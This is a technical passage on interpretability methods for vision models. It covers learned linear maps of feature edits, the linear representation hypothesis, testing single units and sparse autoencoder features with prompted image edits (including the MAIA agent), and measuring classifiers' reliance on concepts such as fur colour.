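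The full matrices are far from low-rank. Spectral entropy measures how nearly equal the singular values are. Its maximum here is ln(1,024), or 6.93, which a pure rotation would reach because all 1,024 of its singular values are 1. The observed entropies were between 5.4 and 6.5, equivalent to roughly 220 to 670 equal singular values.

The decomposition of *W* does not show that the edit itself occupies only a few dimensions. *W* both makes the change and copies everything else, and the decomposition sorts pieces by how strongly they amplify their input, regardless of which function they serve. In the blue door example, the edit alters just one of the three outputs, yet the matrix must include other pieces to preserve the paint and sky values. Decomposing *W* minus the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, would separate the change from the copying. The feature decoder further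 complicates the interpretation because it can fill in a plausible car from very incomplete features. Krey and colleagues also caution that a singular direction need not correspond to a concept.

### The direction and length of the predicted shift

Comparing the predicted displacement, *ŷ* − *x*, with the true one, *y* − *x*, tests a prediction more directly than checking whether its decoded image looks right. At ConvNeXt's last stage, the average cosine similarity between the two displacements was about 0.82 to 0.87 for rotations and greyscale. It was much lower for masks and object removal, and close to zero for horizontal mirroring. The pattern was nearly the same for the transformer as for the linear map.

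A cosine of 0.82 means that about 67% of the true displacement's squared length lies along the predicted direction (0.82² ≈ 0.67), and 0.87 means about 76%. Rotation and greyscale are exact operations, so randomness in the editor cannot explain the remainder. Either the features lack some of the necessary information or the maps fail to extract it.

The comparison between global and local changes is not clear-cut, because the predicted and actual displacements both subtract the same original vector. If *x*, *y* and *ŷ* all had the same length and were perpendicular to one another, the prediction would be useless, yet the two displacements would have a cosine similarity of 0.5. This effect is largest when the features change a lot, as in a rotation, and disappears when they barely change. For mirroring, moving the vectors already produces a good mirror image, so the displacement left for the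 map to predict may be small and irregular, which could explain the near-zero result.

Both maps compressed the range of lengths. Krey and colleagues fitted a straight line for each:

linear: predicted length = 2.11 + 0.767 × true length

transformer: predicted length = 6.07 + 0.753 × true length

For a true length of 30, the lines give 25.1 and 28.7, both too short. For a true length of 10, they give 9.8 and 13.6, so the transformer's prediction is too long. The transformer's predictions were still more accurate overall, with a typical error of 4.42 compared with 5.99.

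We would expect the predicted shifts to be too short when part of the change is unpredictable. Suppose an editor adds one of two equally likely styles of police light, and each style shifts the features by 10 units, in perpendicular directions. The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the two shifts, which is 7.1 units long. The short predictions are therefore weak evidence that the maps have the wrong form.

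### Combining and repeating edits

A learned map takes in and outputs the same kind of features, so maps can be applied one after another. On the bedroom photographs, Krey and colleagues could combine most colour changes and prompted edits in this way while preserving the main objects. When two edits affected overlapping areas, both usually appeared, but some detail was lost. Combining masks with rotations often distorted the picture. Perhaps the most impressive case was turning the bedding blue after a 90-degree rotation, because the map for blue bedding had not been trained on rotated bedrooms.

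Applying a single map repeatedly was less successful. The map for a 10-degree hue shift failed before completing the 36 steps around the colour circle, at a point that depended on the photograph. Krey and colleagues attribute this to training images that did not cover all hues and to errors that built up from step to step. Even if each application shrinks some component of the features by only 2%, less than half of it remains after 36 steps (0.98³⁶ ≈ 0.48).

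Hue shifts could still be linear in feature space despite the breakdown, because a single linear map can predict a change perfectly even when no single direction describes it. Suppose two features place each hue on a circle at (cos *θ*, sin *θ*). One fixed rotation matrix then performs every 10-degree step perfectly, although the step moves the features by (−0.015, 0.174) at 0 degrees and by (0.015, −0.174), the opposite direction, at 180 degrees.

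### What accurate prediction establishes

Each row of *W* predicts one number of the edited vector from a weighted sum of the original ones. A shared linear map at ConvNeXt's last stage is in effect a set of 1,024 linear probes, and its success supports the same kind of conclusion. If the map can predict the effect of painting a car's panels blue while leaving the sky unchanged, the original features must carry information that distinguishes panels from sky, in a format that weighted sums can use. The map learns how blue paint changes the features from the edited examples, so its success does not show that the features of a grey car encode anything about blue. Repeating the experiment on a backbone with random weights would show how much of the predictability comes from training.

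Krey and colleagues also limit their claim, saying that a shared linear map is often sufficient for predicting these edits but that this does not make the features intrinsically linear. A small enough piece of a curved surface looks flat. Photographs of cars may occupy such a small piece of feature space that a linear map could fit them well but fail on bedrooms. Applying the map for blue cars to the features of a bed would be a good test of this.

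Unpredictable variation in the edits also makes different maps look more alike than they are. Suppose the rims that an editor paints vary in ways that cannot be predicted from the original features, causing a squared error of 8. If the linear map adds an avoidable error of 1 and the transformer adds 0.5, their totals are 9 and 8.5. The transformer's total is only about 6% lower, although its avoidable error is half as large. Editing each photograph with several seeds would give an estimate of the unavoidable error.

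### Directions, curves and regions

The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent concepts as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 612 papers that had used the term by the end of 2025, with several different meanings. The strong form says that every feature a network uses is a direction, but there are counterexamples, such as language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak form says that some features are directions, which is almost impossible to refute. Another version concerns pairs of inputs that differ in one concept. It holds that the differences between their representations lie in a shared subspace, that a linear probe can measure the concept, and that adding a vector can change it.

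Lee and colleagues argue that a claim of this kind is definite only if it specifies the model, the layer, the feature and the dataset. One of their examples is a network trained on moves from the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were right only 62 to 75% of the time, but probes for "my piece" or "your piece" reached 99%. The network did encode the information linearly, but the first researchers to look had chosen the wrong description of it. Similarly, a network might have a direction for blue surfaces, blue cars or vividly coloured objects, and blue-car edits alone could not show which.

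Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, tested whether a concept has the same direction in different kinds of image. They studied ten changes, such as two to three, clean to dirty and young to old, in 46 vision networks. For each kind of image, such as handwritten digits or raised fingers, they paired pictures from before and after the change so that the paired features were as close as possible. They measured the cosine similarity between each displacement from the "before" features to the "after" features and the average of the other displacements.

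The displacements agreed more than expected by chance in 99.1% of tests within one kind of image, but in only 52.2% of tests across different kinds. For the step from two to three, a transformer trained with labels had similarities of 0.45 to 0.59 within a kind, but its similarities between kinds were no higher than chance in 8 of 12 comparisons. CLIP's similarities between kinds were above chance in all 12, but were only 0.08 to 0.29. The direction from dog to horse carried over between photographs and drawings in almost every case.

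The 99.1% is not very surprising, because displacements tend to point from one group's average features to the other's whenever those averages differ. The size of the similarity is more informative, and 0.45 corresponds to an angle of 63 degrees, which is far from a common direction. The pairs are also only approximate, since a handwritten 2 and its closest 3 differ in more than the digit. Prompted edits could provide better pairs for concepts such as cleanliness, by showing the same carpet or kitchen clean and dirty.

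A theoretical argument for directions comes from Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*. They ask what features must be like if a linear classifier trained on some combinations of concepts is to work on all the others. Under certain conditions, including that training on any suitable subset leads to the same predictions, the features must be a sum with one vector per concept:

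*z* ≈ *u*(body colour) + *u*(rim colour) + *u*(car model) + …

Changes in different concepts must also be perpendicular. Ten body colours and five rim colours would need only 15 vectors to describe all 50 combinations, each as the sum of a body vector and a rim vector. Real networks fit this only partly. In CLIP, SigLIP and DINO models, such sums explained about 40 to 60% of the variation on three test collections, compared with 12 to 42% for a random baseline. Changes in the same concept had an average similarity of 0.53 to 0.55, while changes in different concepts had an average of 0.09 to 0.12. Networks that fitted the sums better also did better on new combinations.

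These results concern one vector for the whole image, whereas Krey and colleagues worked with a vector for each location, which could give different results. The same offset cannot be right for both the door and the sky, but averaging over all locations might make the shift from grey to blue paint fairly constant for cars of similar size.

Other work suggests that concepts have curved shapes in feature space. According to *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026), a concept whose values form an interval would appear as a curve, and one whose values form a circle would appear as a loop. *The Latent Color Subspace* (2026) gives an example from an image generator's compression network. For 400 plain coloured images, three dimensions captured all the variation in the averaged latents, with hue as an angle, saturation as the distance from the centre and lightness as the third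 axis. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) treat features as sums of points on such shapes, with a straight direction as a special case. Their evidence is mainly from language models, where moving along the curve from "Wednesday" to "Thursday" changed the output smoothly.

Fel and colleagues propose another account of DINOv2, in which concepts are regions. On this account, a feature vector is a sum of several weighted averages, each taken over a few typical examples. A patch of a rabbit might be close to "rabbit" among animals, "brown" among colours and "fluffy" among textures. They found that a straight line between two feature vectors soon leaves the area where real features lie, while a path through neighbouring vectors stays close to it. They regard this evidence as preliminary, since other geometries could produce the same pattern.

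The success of a shared linear map cannot decide between these views. A matrix turns straight directions into straight directions, and it can turn a loop into another loop. Fel and colleagues prove the corresponding result for mixtures. If *x* is a weighted average of examples *a*(*j*) with weights *z*(*j*) that add up to 1, then

*Wx* + *b* = Σ *z*(*j*) · [*W* · *a*(*j*) + *b*]

so the output is a mixture of the transformed examples with the same weights.

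Sparse autoencoders are not a neutral test either, because they assume that features are sums of directions. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) compared several measures of how interpretable the units of vision autoencoders are. The measures did not correlate with one another, or with a score based on how well a language model could predict a unit's activity from a description of the unit. A good result on any one measure is therefore poor evidence that the directions match human concepts.

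Edits of graded strength could better distinguish between the views. If blueness is a direction, making a car's paint steadily more vivid should keep moving the features in the same direction. If it is a region around typical examples of blue, the features should approach a limit. If hue is a loop, the direction of movement should turn steadily as the paint goes from blue through violet to red.

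## Testing single units with edited images

A learned map can predict how a whole feature vector changes when an editor paints a car blue, but it doesn't show what any one unit responds to. To find that out, a researcher can test a hypothesis, such as "this unit responds to horns". If the hypothesis is right, adding horns to a picture of a horse should raise the unit's activation, while other edits to the same picture should leave it roughly unchanged.

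### An example with horns

The table gives invented activations for three photographs of horses. Each number is the unit's highest activation anywhere in the photograph. Suppose the unit exceeds 4.0 on only 1% of ordinary photographs.

| Photograph | Original | No-change control | Horns added | Straw hat added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse in a field | 1.0 | 1.1 | 6.2 | 1.4 |
| Horse in a stable | 0.8 | 0.9 | 5.3 | 1.0 |
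| Horse on a beach | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Average | 1.0 | 1.1 | 4.3 | 1.3 |

After subtracting the no-change control, the average effect is 3.2 for the horns and 0.2 for the hat. The hat is a control edit that puts a new object of similar size in the same place, so a unit that responded to anything unusual on a horse's head would have responded to the hat too. The hat can't rule out that the unit responds to curved, pointed shapes in general. Adding a bent twig to the horse's mane could test that.

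The average also hides the fact that adding horns had almost no effect on the unit's response to the beach picture. Perhaps the editor drew the horns badly, or the response also depends on something that the field and the stable have in common. Looking at the edited picture and testing more beach pictures would help show which explanation is right.

Replacing an antelope's horns with bare fur tests whether the unit's high activation depends on the horns. If the activation stays high, something else about the antelope is enough to activate the unit, and "horns" is at best an incomplete description of what it detects.

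### An agent that runs the experiments

A person can test a few units this way, but a network has thousands. MAIA, a system that Rott Shaham and colleagues built in 2024, automates the work. Its central component, the vision-language model GPT-4V, receives documentation for a set of tools and writes short Python programs that use them. A program can fetch the photographs that activate a unit most, generate new pictures with the diffusion model Stable Diffusion, or edit pictures with InstructPix2Pix. MAIA runs the program and returns the unit's activations and copies of the pictures with the most active areas highlighted. GPT-4V then revises its hypotheses and writes another program, repeating this until it produces a final description and a short label.

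According to the documentation, the editing tool generates a picture from a caption and then edits it, so both images in each pair are synthetic. Under the same documentation, GPT-4V must request replacements, never removals, because InstructPix2Pix follows them more reliably. For example, MAIA replaces a bowtie with a plain shirt instead of removing it. The shirt might then cause a fall in activation, which is another reason to include a control edit.

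Rott Shaham and colleagues ran MAIA on 100 randomly chosen units in each of three networks: ResNet-152, a DINO transformer and CLIP's ResNet-50 image encoder. They compared its descriptions with those of MILAN, a captioning model that works only from the photographs that activate a unit most. Eight interpretability researchers also used MAIA's tools to describe a quarter of the units. They needed a median of seven interactions per unit, and as many as 39 for the difficult ones.

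Nobody knows the correct description of a real unit, so the comparison tested how well each description predicted the unit's activations. GPT-4 turned each description into prompts for seven pictures that should activate the unit and seven that should not. With three descriptions, that made 42 prompts per unit. Another copy of GPT-4 then picked the seven prompts that best fitted each description and the seven that fitted it worst. If a description is good, the unit should respond strongly to pictures made from the best-fitting prompts and weakly to those made from the worst-fitting ones.

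| Network and pictures | MILAN | MAIA | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, matching | 2.99 | 3.50 | 4.15 |
| ResNet-152, not matching | 1.42 | 1.33 | 1.34 |
| CLIP, matching | 2.79 | 3.41 | 3.29 |
| CLIP, not matching | 1.74 | 1.75 | 1.89 |

MAIA's matching pictures produced higher activations than MILAN's in all six DINO layers, although the published averages for DINO don't agree with the layer-by-layer figures in the same table.

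MAIA's advantage came mostly from later layers. In the last stage of ResNet-152, the matching pictures averaged 5.41 for MILAN, 7.10 for MAIA and 7.89 for the experts. In the first stage, the figures were 0.82, 0.78 and 0.46, so experimenting did not help there. Early units often respond to simple patterns such as edges, which are hard to isolate by generating or editing pictures of everyday objects. If all three descriptions miss what a unit responds to, the test is likely to miss it too, because the 42 prompts are unlikely to include it.

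To test descriptions against known answers, Rott Shaham and colleagues built 85 artificial units from an object detector that takes written descriptions. Some units responded to one concept, such as stripes, and others to either of two, such as birds or dogs. A third group responded to one concept only in the presence of another, such as a dog with a leash. Human judges chose which of two descriptions was closer to the true concept. They preferred MAIA's descriptions to MILAN's 73% of the time, the experts' to MILAN's 83% of the time, and MAIA's to the experts' 53% of the time. These units can respond only to things that a detector can find by name, so none of them detects edges or the wheel-and-spoke pattern that flowers share with bicycle wheels.

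### What the tools contributed

Rott Shaham and colleagues also ran tests with tools removed, on the units that the experts had described. The table shows the average activation on matching pictures minus the average on non-matching ones.

| Tools available | ResNet-152 | DINO | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top photographs only | 1.99 | 1.85 | 0.44 |
| Synthetic pictures only | 2.23 | 2.21 | 1.87 |

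Both versions did worse on average than the full system, which often looked at the top photographs before testing hypotheses on synthetic pictures. No version removed only the editor, so the experiment does not show how much editing helps beyond generating new pictures.

A practical trial gives better evidence that MAIA's experiments are informative. Rott Shaham and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to recognise four dog breeds from pictures in which each breed usually appeared against a particular background, then tested it on pictures with the backgrounds switched. MAIA examined 50 units in the last layer and kept the 22 it judged to respond to a single breed regardless of background.

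| Units that the classifier used | Accuracy with switched backgrounds |
|---|---|
| All 512 (original network) | 73.1% |
| 50 chosen by a statistical method | 77.9% |
| 22 of those 50, chosen at random | 70.5% |
| 22 chosen by the statistical method | 75.7% |
| 22 of those 50, chosen by MAIA | 83.7% |

Using fewer units can't explain the improvement, since the other sets of 22 units did much worse. But the dog pictures came from an earlier version of Stable Diffusion, so MAIA's synthetic test pictures probably suited this network better than they would suit one trained on photographs.

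MAIA still needed supervision. In one case, it generated an underwater picture that activated a unit more than any of the photographs had, then stopped experimenting and gave the unit an overly specific label. Rott Shaham and colleagues call this confirmation bias and also warn that MAIA draws conclusions from small samples. The prompt may have contributed, because it instructs GPT-4V to update its hypotheses only when activations are higher than in earlier experiments. This favors finding one extreme picture over learning what usually activates the unit.

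As a partial safeguard, MAIA can ask a fresh copy of GPT-4V, which doesn't know the current hypothesis, to describe the pictures. That reduces biased readings of the pictures but does nothing about having too few of them. A fixed minimum number of pictures per hypothesis, each with a control edit, would be a more direct remedy. (A later agent, SAIA, tests a model's scores instead of its units.)

### Descriptions of everything a unit does

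A unit may respond to horns and also, more weakly, to branches, antlers and bicycle handlebars. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that earlier human studies missed this because they showed raters only a unit's top images and asked whether the description fitted them. This measures recall, the share of strongly activating images that match the description, but not how many other images match the description without activating the unit.

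Oikarinen and colleagues instead measured the correlation over a whole collection of images:

*ρ* = average of [(*a* − *μ*(*a*)) · (*c* − *μ*(*c*))] / [*σ*(*a*) · *σ*(*c*)]

Here *a* is the unit's activation on an image, and *c* is 1 if the description fits the image and 0 if it doesn't. *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of each variable.

Suppose that a unit is either on or off, and that it is on for 100 of 10,000 images, all showing dogs' faces. Another 50 images show dogs' faces but leave it off, and 4,000 images in total contain an animal. "Animal" and "dog's face" both have perfect recall, but their correlations with the unit's activity are 0.12 and 0.81, so "dog's face" is clearly a much better description.

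Having three people check one description against every image would have cost about $600. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore used SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, to find the images most likely to affect the correlation, and corrected the result for this uneven sampling. Two raters checked each of 90 images per description. The study cost $720 and covered 100 units in each of two networks trained on ImageNet, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer.

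| Method | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Linear Explanations, limited to one concept | 0.195 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.160 |
| MAIA, with GPT-4o | 0.125 |
| INVERT | 0.122 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.120 |

Linear Explanations chooses the concept that best fits a unit's whole range of activity. Its lead could be partly due to its use of SigLIP, which also helped combine the raters' answers in half of the results. But it still came first when SigLIP was not used to combine them.

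MAIA was the only one of the five methods that could edit pictures, and it did no better than much simpler ones. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that methods based on language models focus too much on the highest activations, which makes their descriptions too specific. They also suggest that the quality of these descriptions varies more from unit to unit. This is not evidence against editing itself, because an edit can establish that horns drive a unit's response to a horse even if horns account for little of its activity on other images. But it does mean that an agent should test images that activate the unit weakly as well as those that activate it most.

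Even the best method's correlation of 0.195 accounts for less than 4% of the variation in activity. The raters made mistakes at an estimated rate of 13%, which may have lowered all the scores, but many units probably also can't be summarized well in a short phrase.

### Editing compared with generating from scratch

Another way to test "horns" is to generate many new pictures of horns and count how often the unit is strongly active. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, do this with a method called SIEVE. It skips units without a clear preference, takes the 20 photographs that most activate each remaining unit and crops them to the active area. It then sorts the crops into groups and uses CLIP to find the words that best fit each group. Each resulting concept becomes a prompt for an image generator. The activation rate is

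AR = (generated pictures with activation above *T*) / (all generated pictures)

where *T* is the level that the unit exceeds on only 1% of ordinary photographs. For one unit in a ResNet-18, "curly dense coat" had a rate of 98% and a competing hypothesis about small round beards only 26%.

On the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50, SIEVE had a mean activation rate of 86.3%, compared with 57.9% for CLIP-Dissect using the same list of about 3,000 common words. SIEVE's score is this high partly because it discards hypotheses whose rate is below the initial mean and averages only the rest. This is sensible for a researcher who wants reliable labels, but without this step the mean was 72.9%.

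A high rate shows that the concept, together with whatever the generator usually draws around it, is enough to activate the unit in those pictures. The unit may still not be selective for the concept. For example, pictures of horned animals also tend to contain hooves, fur and grass, and the unit could be responding to those. The table below uses made-up data to compare three units that would all pass the test.

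| What the unit responds to | Activation rate for "horned animal" | Horse in a field | Same horse with horns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horns | 90% | 1.0 | 6.2 |
| Hoofed animals | 90% | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Grassland | 90% | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The matched edit distinguishes a response to horns from a response to hooves or grass because the hooves and grass stay in the picture when the horns are removed. Generating pictures of hoofed animals without horns would also help, but they would differ from the horned ones in pose, lighting and much else, so it would take many pictures to average out those differences.

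*Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) describes a real case of sufficiency without selectivity. The researchers looked for a unit in DINOv2 that responded to pictures associated with Brazil. They found one that was active on their chosen examples, but the ImageNet photographs that activated it most showed lamps.

Newly generated pictures have the advantage of variety, whereas adding horns to ten horses shows little about horns on goats, on helmets or in cartoons. But generated pictures work less well for unusual kinds of image. Ji and colleagues found that SIEVE's mean rate was 75.5% for a network trained on satellite images, compared with 84.4% for one trained on ordinary scenes, and the generated pictures looked quite unlike the satellite images. Editing real satellite images should reduce this mismatch, if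 the editor can handle them. For most units, it would make sense to generate varied pictures and then edit each one, so that the test has both variety and matched pairs.

### Sparse autoencoder units

A neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so any one label for it will be incomplete. Researchers train sparse autoencoders partly to get units with a single meaning, and they can test these units with edited images just as they test neurons.

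In *ANYBOTTLE*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) used MAIA's approach to name such units. Their method builds a classifier from a small selection of the 8,192 units in a sparse autoencoder. It needed about 34 units for an easy task with ten classes and 447 for classifying skin lesions. This selection makes experiments on each unit affordable. Oikarinen and colleagues paid roughly $0.65 to $1.16 per unit to run MAIA with GPT-4o, and at those prices all 8,192 units would cost about $5,300 to $9,500.

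Stammer and colleagues used OpenMAIA, an open-source version of MAIA, with the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B and the newer image editor FLUX.1-Kontext. The agent's instructions are more demanding than the original ones. If a unit seems to respond to dogs, the agent should find out whether it is responding to the shape, texture, colour, a single part or the background. It might recolour a dog and check whether the unit still responds, or change the fur while keeping the outline. The agent also receives a map of where in the image the unit is active.

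However, the instructions let the agent answer without any experiment if it considers the top photographs decisive. It also works from a written summary of the top four photographs, because the pictures don't fit into the model's input. It named one unit "gas-station fuel nozzle / car fuel-filler inlet", although several of the pictures that activated the unit more plausibly showed a chainsaw handle. Stammer and colleagues did not systematically verify the names, and they recommend that people check them.

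*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) describes a more tightly controlled procedure for testing the sparse autoencoder units of a driving model. An object detector lists what the front camera shows, a small vision-language model proposes at most one edit from a fixed set of types, and a diffusion editor makes the change. The driving model then runs again with the edited image in place of the original frame and with the same past motion and intended route. Because these other inputs are fixed, a change in a unit's response can't be due to a difference in the car's speed, for example. The fixed set of edit types makes results from many scenes easier to combine than those from MAIA's improvised experiments, but it limits the hypotheses that the procedure can test.

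### Causes elsewhere in the picture

In a transformer, editing the part of a picture where a unit is most active can miss what activates it, because attention carries information between distant locations. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, studied a unit in CLIP that they named "despair". In one picture, it was most active on a patch of floor in the background, but a frowning face and spilled pills together activated it.

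To find such causes, Han and colleagues traced the unit's activation backwards through the network and calculated how much each patch of the image contributed to it. They checked the result by adding patches of the original image to a blank one in ranked order, highest first. The unit's activity recovered faster when they ranked patches by calculated contribution than when they ranked them by the unit's activity at each patch.

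Han and colleagues also inspected 100 units at each layer by hand. Units whose activity was in a different place from its cause were rare before layer 9 but made up about 14% at layer 22. They acknowledge that this judgement is subjective, but 14% is still too many to ignore when testing units in late layers.

An edit to the floor might have no effect on the "despair" unit, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the unit doesn't clearly depend on the picture's content. Measuring activity only inside the edited area could miss effects elsewhere, since an edit to the pills could change the activity on the floor. Recording the unit's activity at every location is therefore safer.

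This unit should also be tested with combined edits. One edit could replace the pills with sweets, another could turn the frown into a smile, and a third could do both. If the unit responds only when pills and a frown appear together, either single edit should stop the response. These edits also keep the rest of the scene intact, whereas a few patches on a blank background make a picture unlike any in the network's training data.

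### Changing the unit instead of the picture

Image edits test whether the picture affects a unit, but a researcher can also keep the picture fixed and change the unit to test whether it affects the network's output. Stevens and colleagues changed the activity of one sparse autoencoder unit and added only the resulting difference to the original features, as Gu and colleagues did. They then passed the altered features through the rest of the network, rather than decoding them into an image, and compared the network's output with its original output.

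Stevens and colleagues found a unit in a CLIP network that was active on blue feathers. When they suppressed it for a photograph of a blue jay, the classifier's answer changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue plumage. They also suppressed a "sand" unit in DINOv2 at every location of a beach scene. A classifier that labels each part of the picture then labelled the sandy areas "earth, ground" or "water", and the labels for the rest of the scene hardly changed.

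These results fit the units' labels well, but they are individual examples that people found by exploring the units interactively. Suppressing other active units by the same amount would show how unusual such specific effects are.

Ji and colleagues tested single neurons in the same way, setting their activity to zero and measuring the loss of accuracy in each class. One neuron in ResNet-50 responded mainly to cats' eyes, and removing it reduced accuracy mostly on cats and their relatives. This is stronger evidence than a change in the network's answer to one image, because it covers many images and shows which classes were barely affected.

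Even together, the two kinds of test don't show how much of an edit's effect on the classifier's answer comes through the unit. Turning a blue jay's feathers grey might reduce the "blue feathers" unit's activity, and suppressing the unit might change the answer, but the edit could still affect the answer mainly through other units. To check this, the researcher can edit the feathers while holding the unit at its value for the original photograph. Suppose the edit normally lowers the score for "blue jay" by 4 points, but by only 1 point when the unit is held fixed. Restoring this one unit then undoes three quarters of the edit's effect. If the score still falls by nearly 4 points, the unit responds to blue feathers but has little to do with how this edit changes the answer.

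## From edited images to the classifier's decisions

Holding a unit fixed shows how much of an edit's effect on the answer depends on that unit. Testing whether the edit affects the answer at all is easier, because it takes only the network's outputs for the original and edited images. Researchers can run this test even on a system whose internal features they can't access.

### Stable accuracy on edited cars

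Krey and colleagues ran such a test using frozen ConvNeXt and SwinV2 backbones, whose features clearly changed with the edits. They trained final layers on the original photographs, and these layers identified the correct car model in 74% of unedited test photographs. With ConvNeXt, accuracy stayed stable under prompted edits, colour changes and masks, and fell most under rotations and flips.

A good car classifier should ignore blue paint, but some of this stability may come from the training. For each backbone, Krey and colleagues trained one final layer on the original photographs and another on the originals plus manipulated versions, including cars painted blue with their labels unchanged. Even the layer trained without the manipulated versions used pictures randomly distorted by RandAugment, which usually varies colour and contrast. The result shows that a final layer can learn to ignore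 these edits, but a classifier trained without such examples might not.

Stable accuracy can also hide changed answers. Suppose a classifier gets 74 of 100 cars right, and blue paint turns six right answers wrong and six wrong answers right. Accuracy is still 74%, although at least 12 answers have changed. A finer measure, which Krey and colleagues also used, is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two sets of class probabilities *P* and *Q*:

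JSD = ½ Σ *P* · log(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* · log(*Q*/*M*), with *M* = (*P* + *Q*)/2

If an edit lowers the probability of the right model from 0.9 to 0.6 and one other model has the rest, the classifier's answer stays the same, but the divergence is 0.063. The divergence is 0 when the probabilities are identical, and its maximum is 0.69.

Because the final layer is linear, a change of *Δz* in its input *z* changes the lead of class *c* over class *c*′ by

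(*w*(*c*) − *w*(*c*′)) · *Δz*

Suppose the difference between the two lists of weights has length 1, and the edit moves *z* by 10 units almost at right angles to it, with a cosine of −0.02. The lead then shrinks by only 0.2. If it was 3 before the edit, it is 2.8 afterwards, so the classifier still picks the same car model even though the features have moved a long way.

### The causal concept effect

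Suppose researchers want to know how much dark fur raises a classifier's score for "cat". They can't simply compare its scores on dark and light animals if most of the dark animals in their photographs are cats. The causal concept effect, which Goyal and colleagues introduced in 2019, instead compares the scores after someone has set the concept:

CaCE = E[*F*(*I*) | do(*X* = 1)] − E[*F*(*I*) | do(*X* = 0)]

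Here *F*(*I*) is the classifier's output for image *I*, *X* is 1 for dark fur and 0 for light fur, and E is an average over images. The "do" means that the researcher sets the fur colour, whatever animal is in the picture. With prompted edits, the researcher makes a dark and a light version of every photograph and takes the difference between the two versions' average scores.

Opposite effects cancel in this average. If dark fur raises the score by 0.3 on half of the photographs and lowers it by 0.3 on the other half, the causal concept effect is 0, even though fur colour changes the score of every photograph. Averaging the sizes of the effects gives 0.3, but then random fluctuations no longer cancel either.

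Comparing only two versions of a single photograph can also miss an effect. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (Penzel and Denzler, 2026) gives the example of a young person whose hair changes from brown to grey to white. An age classifier might raise its estimate for grey hair and lower it again for white, because some young people bleach their hair. Comparing only brown with white would then show almost no effect.

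### Measuring gradual edits

Penzel and Denzler's method makes a series of edited versions of one photograph by raising the editor's text guidance scale in equal steps. They run the classifier on every version and calculate the expected property gradient magnitude:

score = (1/*N*) · Σ |∇*F*(*x*)|

*N* is the number of versions, and ∇*F*(*x*) is the slope of the output at version *x*, estimated from neighbouring versions, for example as half the difference between the next output and the previous one. A score of 0.01 means the output changes by one percentage point per step on average. With only two versions, the score is the size of the difference between their outputs.

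If the output only rises, the changes at each step add up to the total rise, so the score is roughly the total rise divided by the number of steps. Halving the step size would therefore halve the score, so scores are comparable only between series with the same number of steps.

To check whether a change is systematic, Penzel and Denzler shuffle the outputs 10,000 times and recalculate the score each time. They call the result significant if fewer than 1% of the shuffled orders give a score as extreme as the original. A systematic change often gives an unusually low score. For example, the outputs 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 change by 0.25 per step in their original order, but by about 0.69 per step in the order 0.5, 0, 1, 0.25, 0.75. The test also has to count unusually high scores, because an output that zigzags regularly scores higher than most of its shuffled versions.

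A significant result shows only that the order of the versions matters. Neighbouring versions look alike, so any gradual change in the picture, including a side effect that grows with the guidance scale, can produce a smooth output. Running the same series of scales with a different instruction, such as one to change the animal's collar, would show how much of the effect is specific to fur colour.

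### Three classifiers for cats and dogs

To test the method on classifiers with a known bias, Penzel and Denzler used LLaVA, a vision-language model, to sort photographs of cats and dogs by whether the animal had dark fur. They then trained three copies of ConvMixer, a small convolutional network: one on cats and dogs of both shades, one on only dark cats and light dogs, and one on only light cats and dark dogs. The table shows their accuracy on unedited test photographs.

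| Training photographs | All test animals | Dark cats, light dogs | Light cats, dark dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All kinds (unbiased) | 90.71% | 92.52% | 89.22% |
| Dark cats, light dogs | 69.40% | 93.92% | 45.78% |
| Light cats, dark dogs | 70.93% | 48.45% | 92.75% |

The accuracy of the model trained on dark cats falls from 93.92% to 45.78% when the colours are reversed. The model clearly relies on fur colour, but it also uses other features, because a classifier that used only colour would get almost every animal in the reversed set wrong.

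Penzel and Denzler then used prompted edits to test this reliance one photograph at a time. They edited the images with a version of InstructPix2Pix that uses LLaVA to make the instructions more specific. For a photograph of a light-furred dog, they used the instruction "change the fur color to black" and raised the text scale from 1.05 to 14.7 in steps of 0.15, producing 92 versions. Both biased models' predictions changed as the scale increased. The unbiased model's output for "cat" also rose, but the model still classified every version as a dog.

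The scores separate the models much less clearly than the answers do: they were 0.0109 and 0.0110 for the biased models and 0.0099 for the unbiased one. Over 92 versions, a score of 0.0099 adds up to a total change in output of about 0.91. An output that rose steadily without reaching the threshold of 0.5 could not have changed that much, so the unbiased model's output must have moved both up and down. The score counts movement in both directions, so it should be read together with the curve of outputs.

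A statistically significant effect can still be unimportant. When Penzel and Denzler darkened the background of the same photograph instead, the model trained on dark cats had a score of only 0.00006. The result was significant, but it adds up to about half a percentage point over the whole series.

Penzel and Denzler also repeated the fur edits on all the test photographs and reported these average scores:

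| Edit | Unbiased model | Trained on dark cats | Trained on dark dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light cats darkened | 0.0010 | 0.0025 | 0.0041 |
| Dark cats lightened | 0.0015 | 0.0047 | 0.0031 |
| Light dogs darkened | 0.0009 | 0.0034 | 0.0030 |
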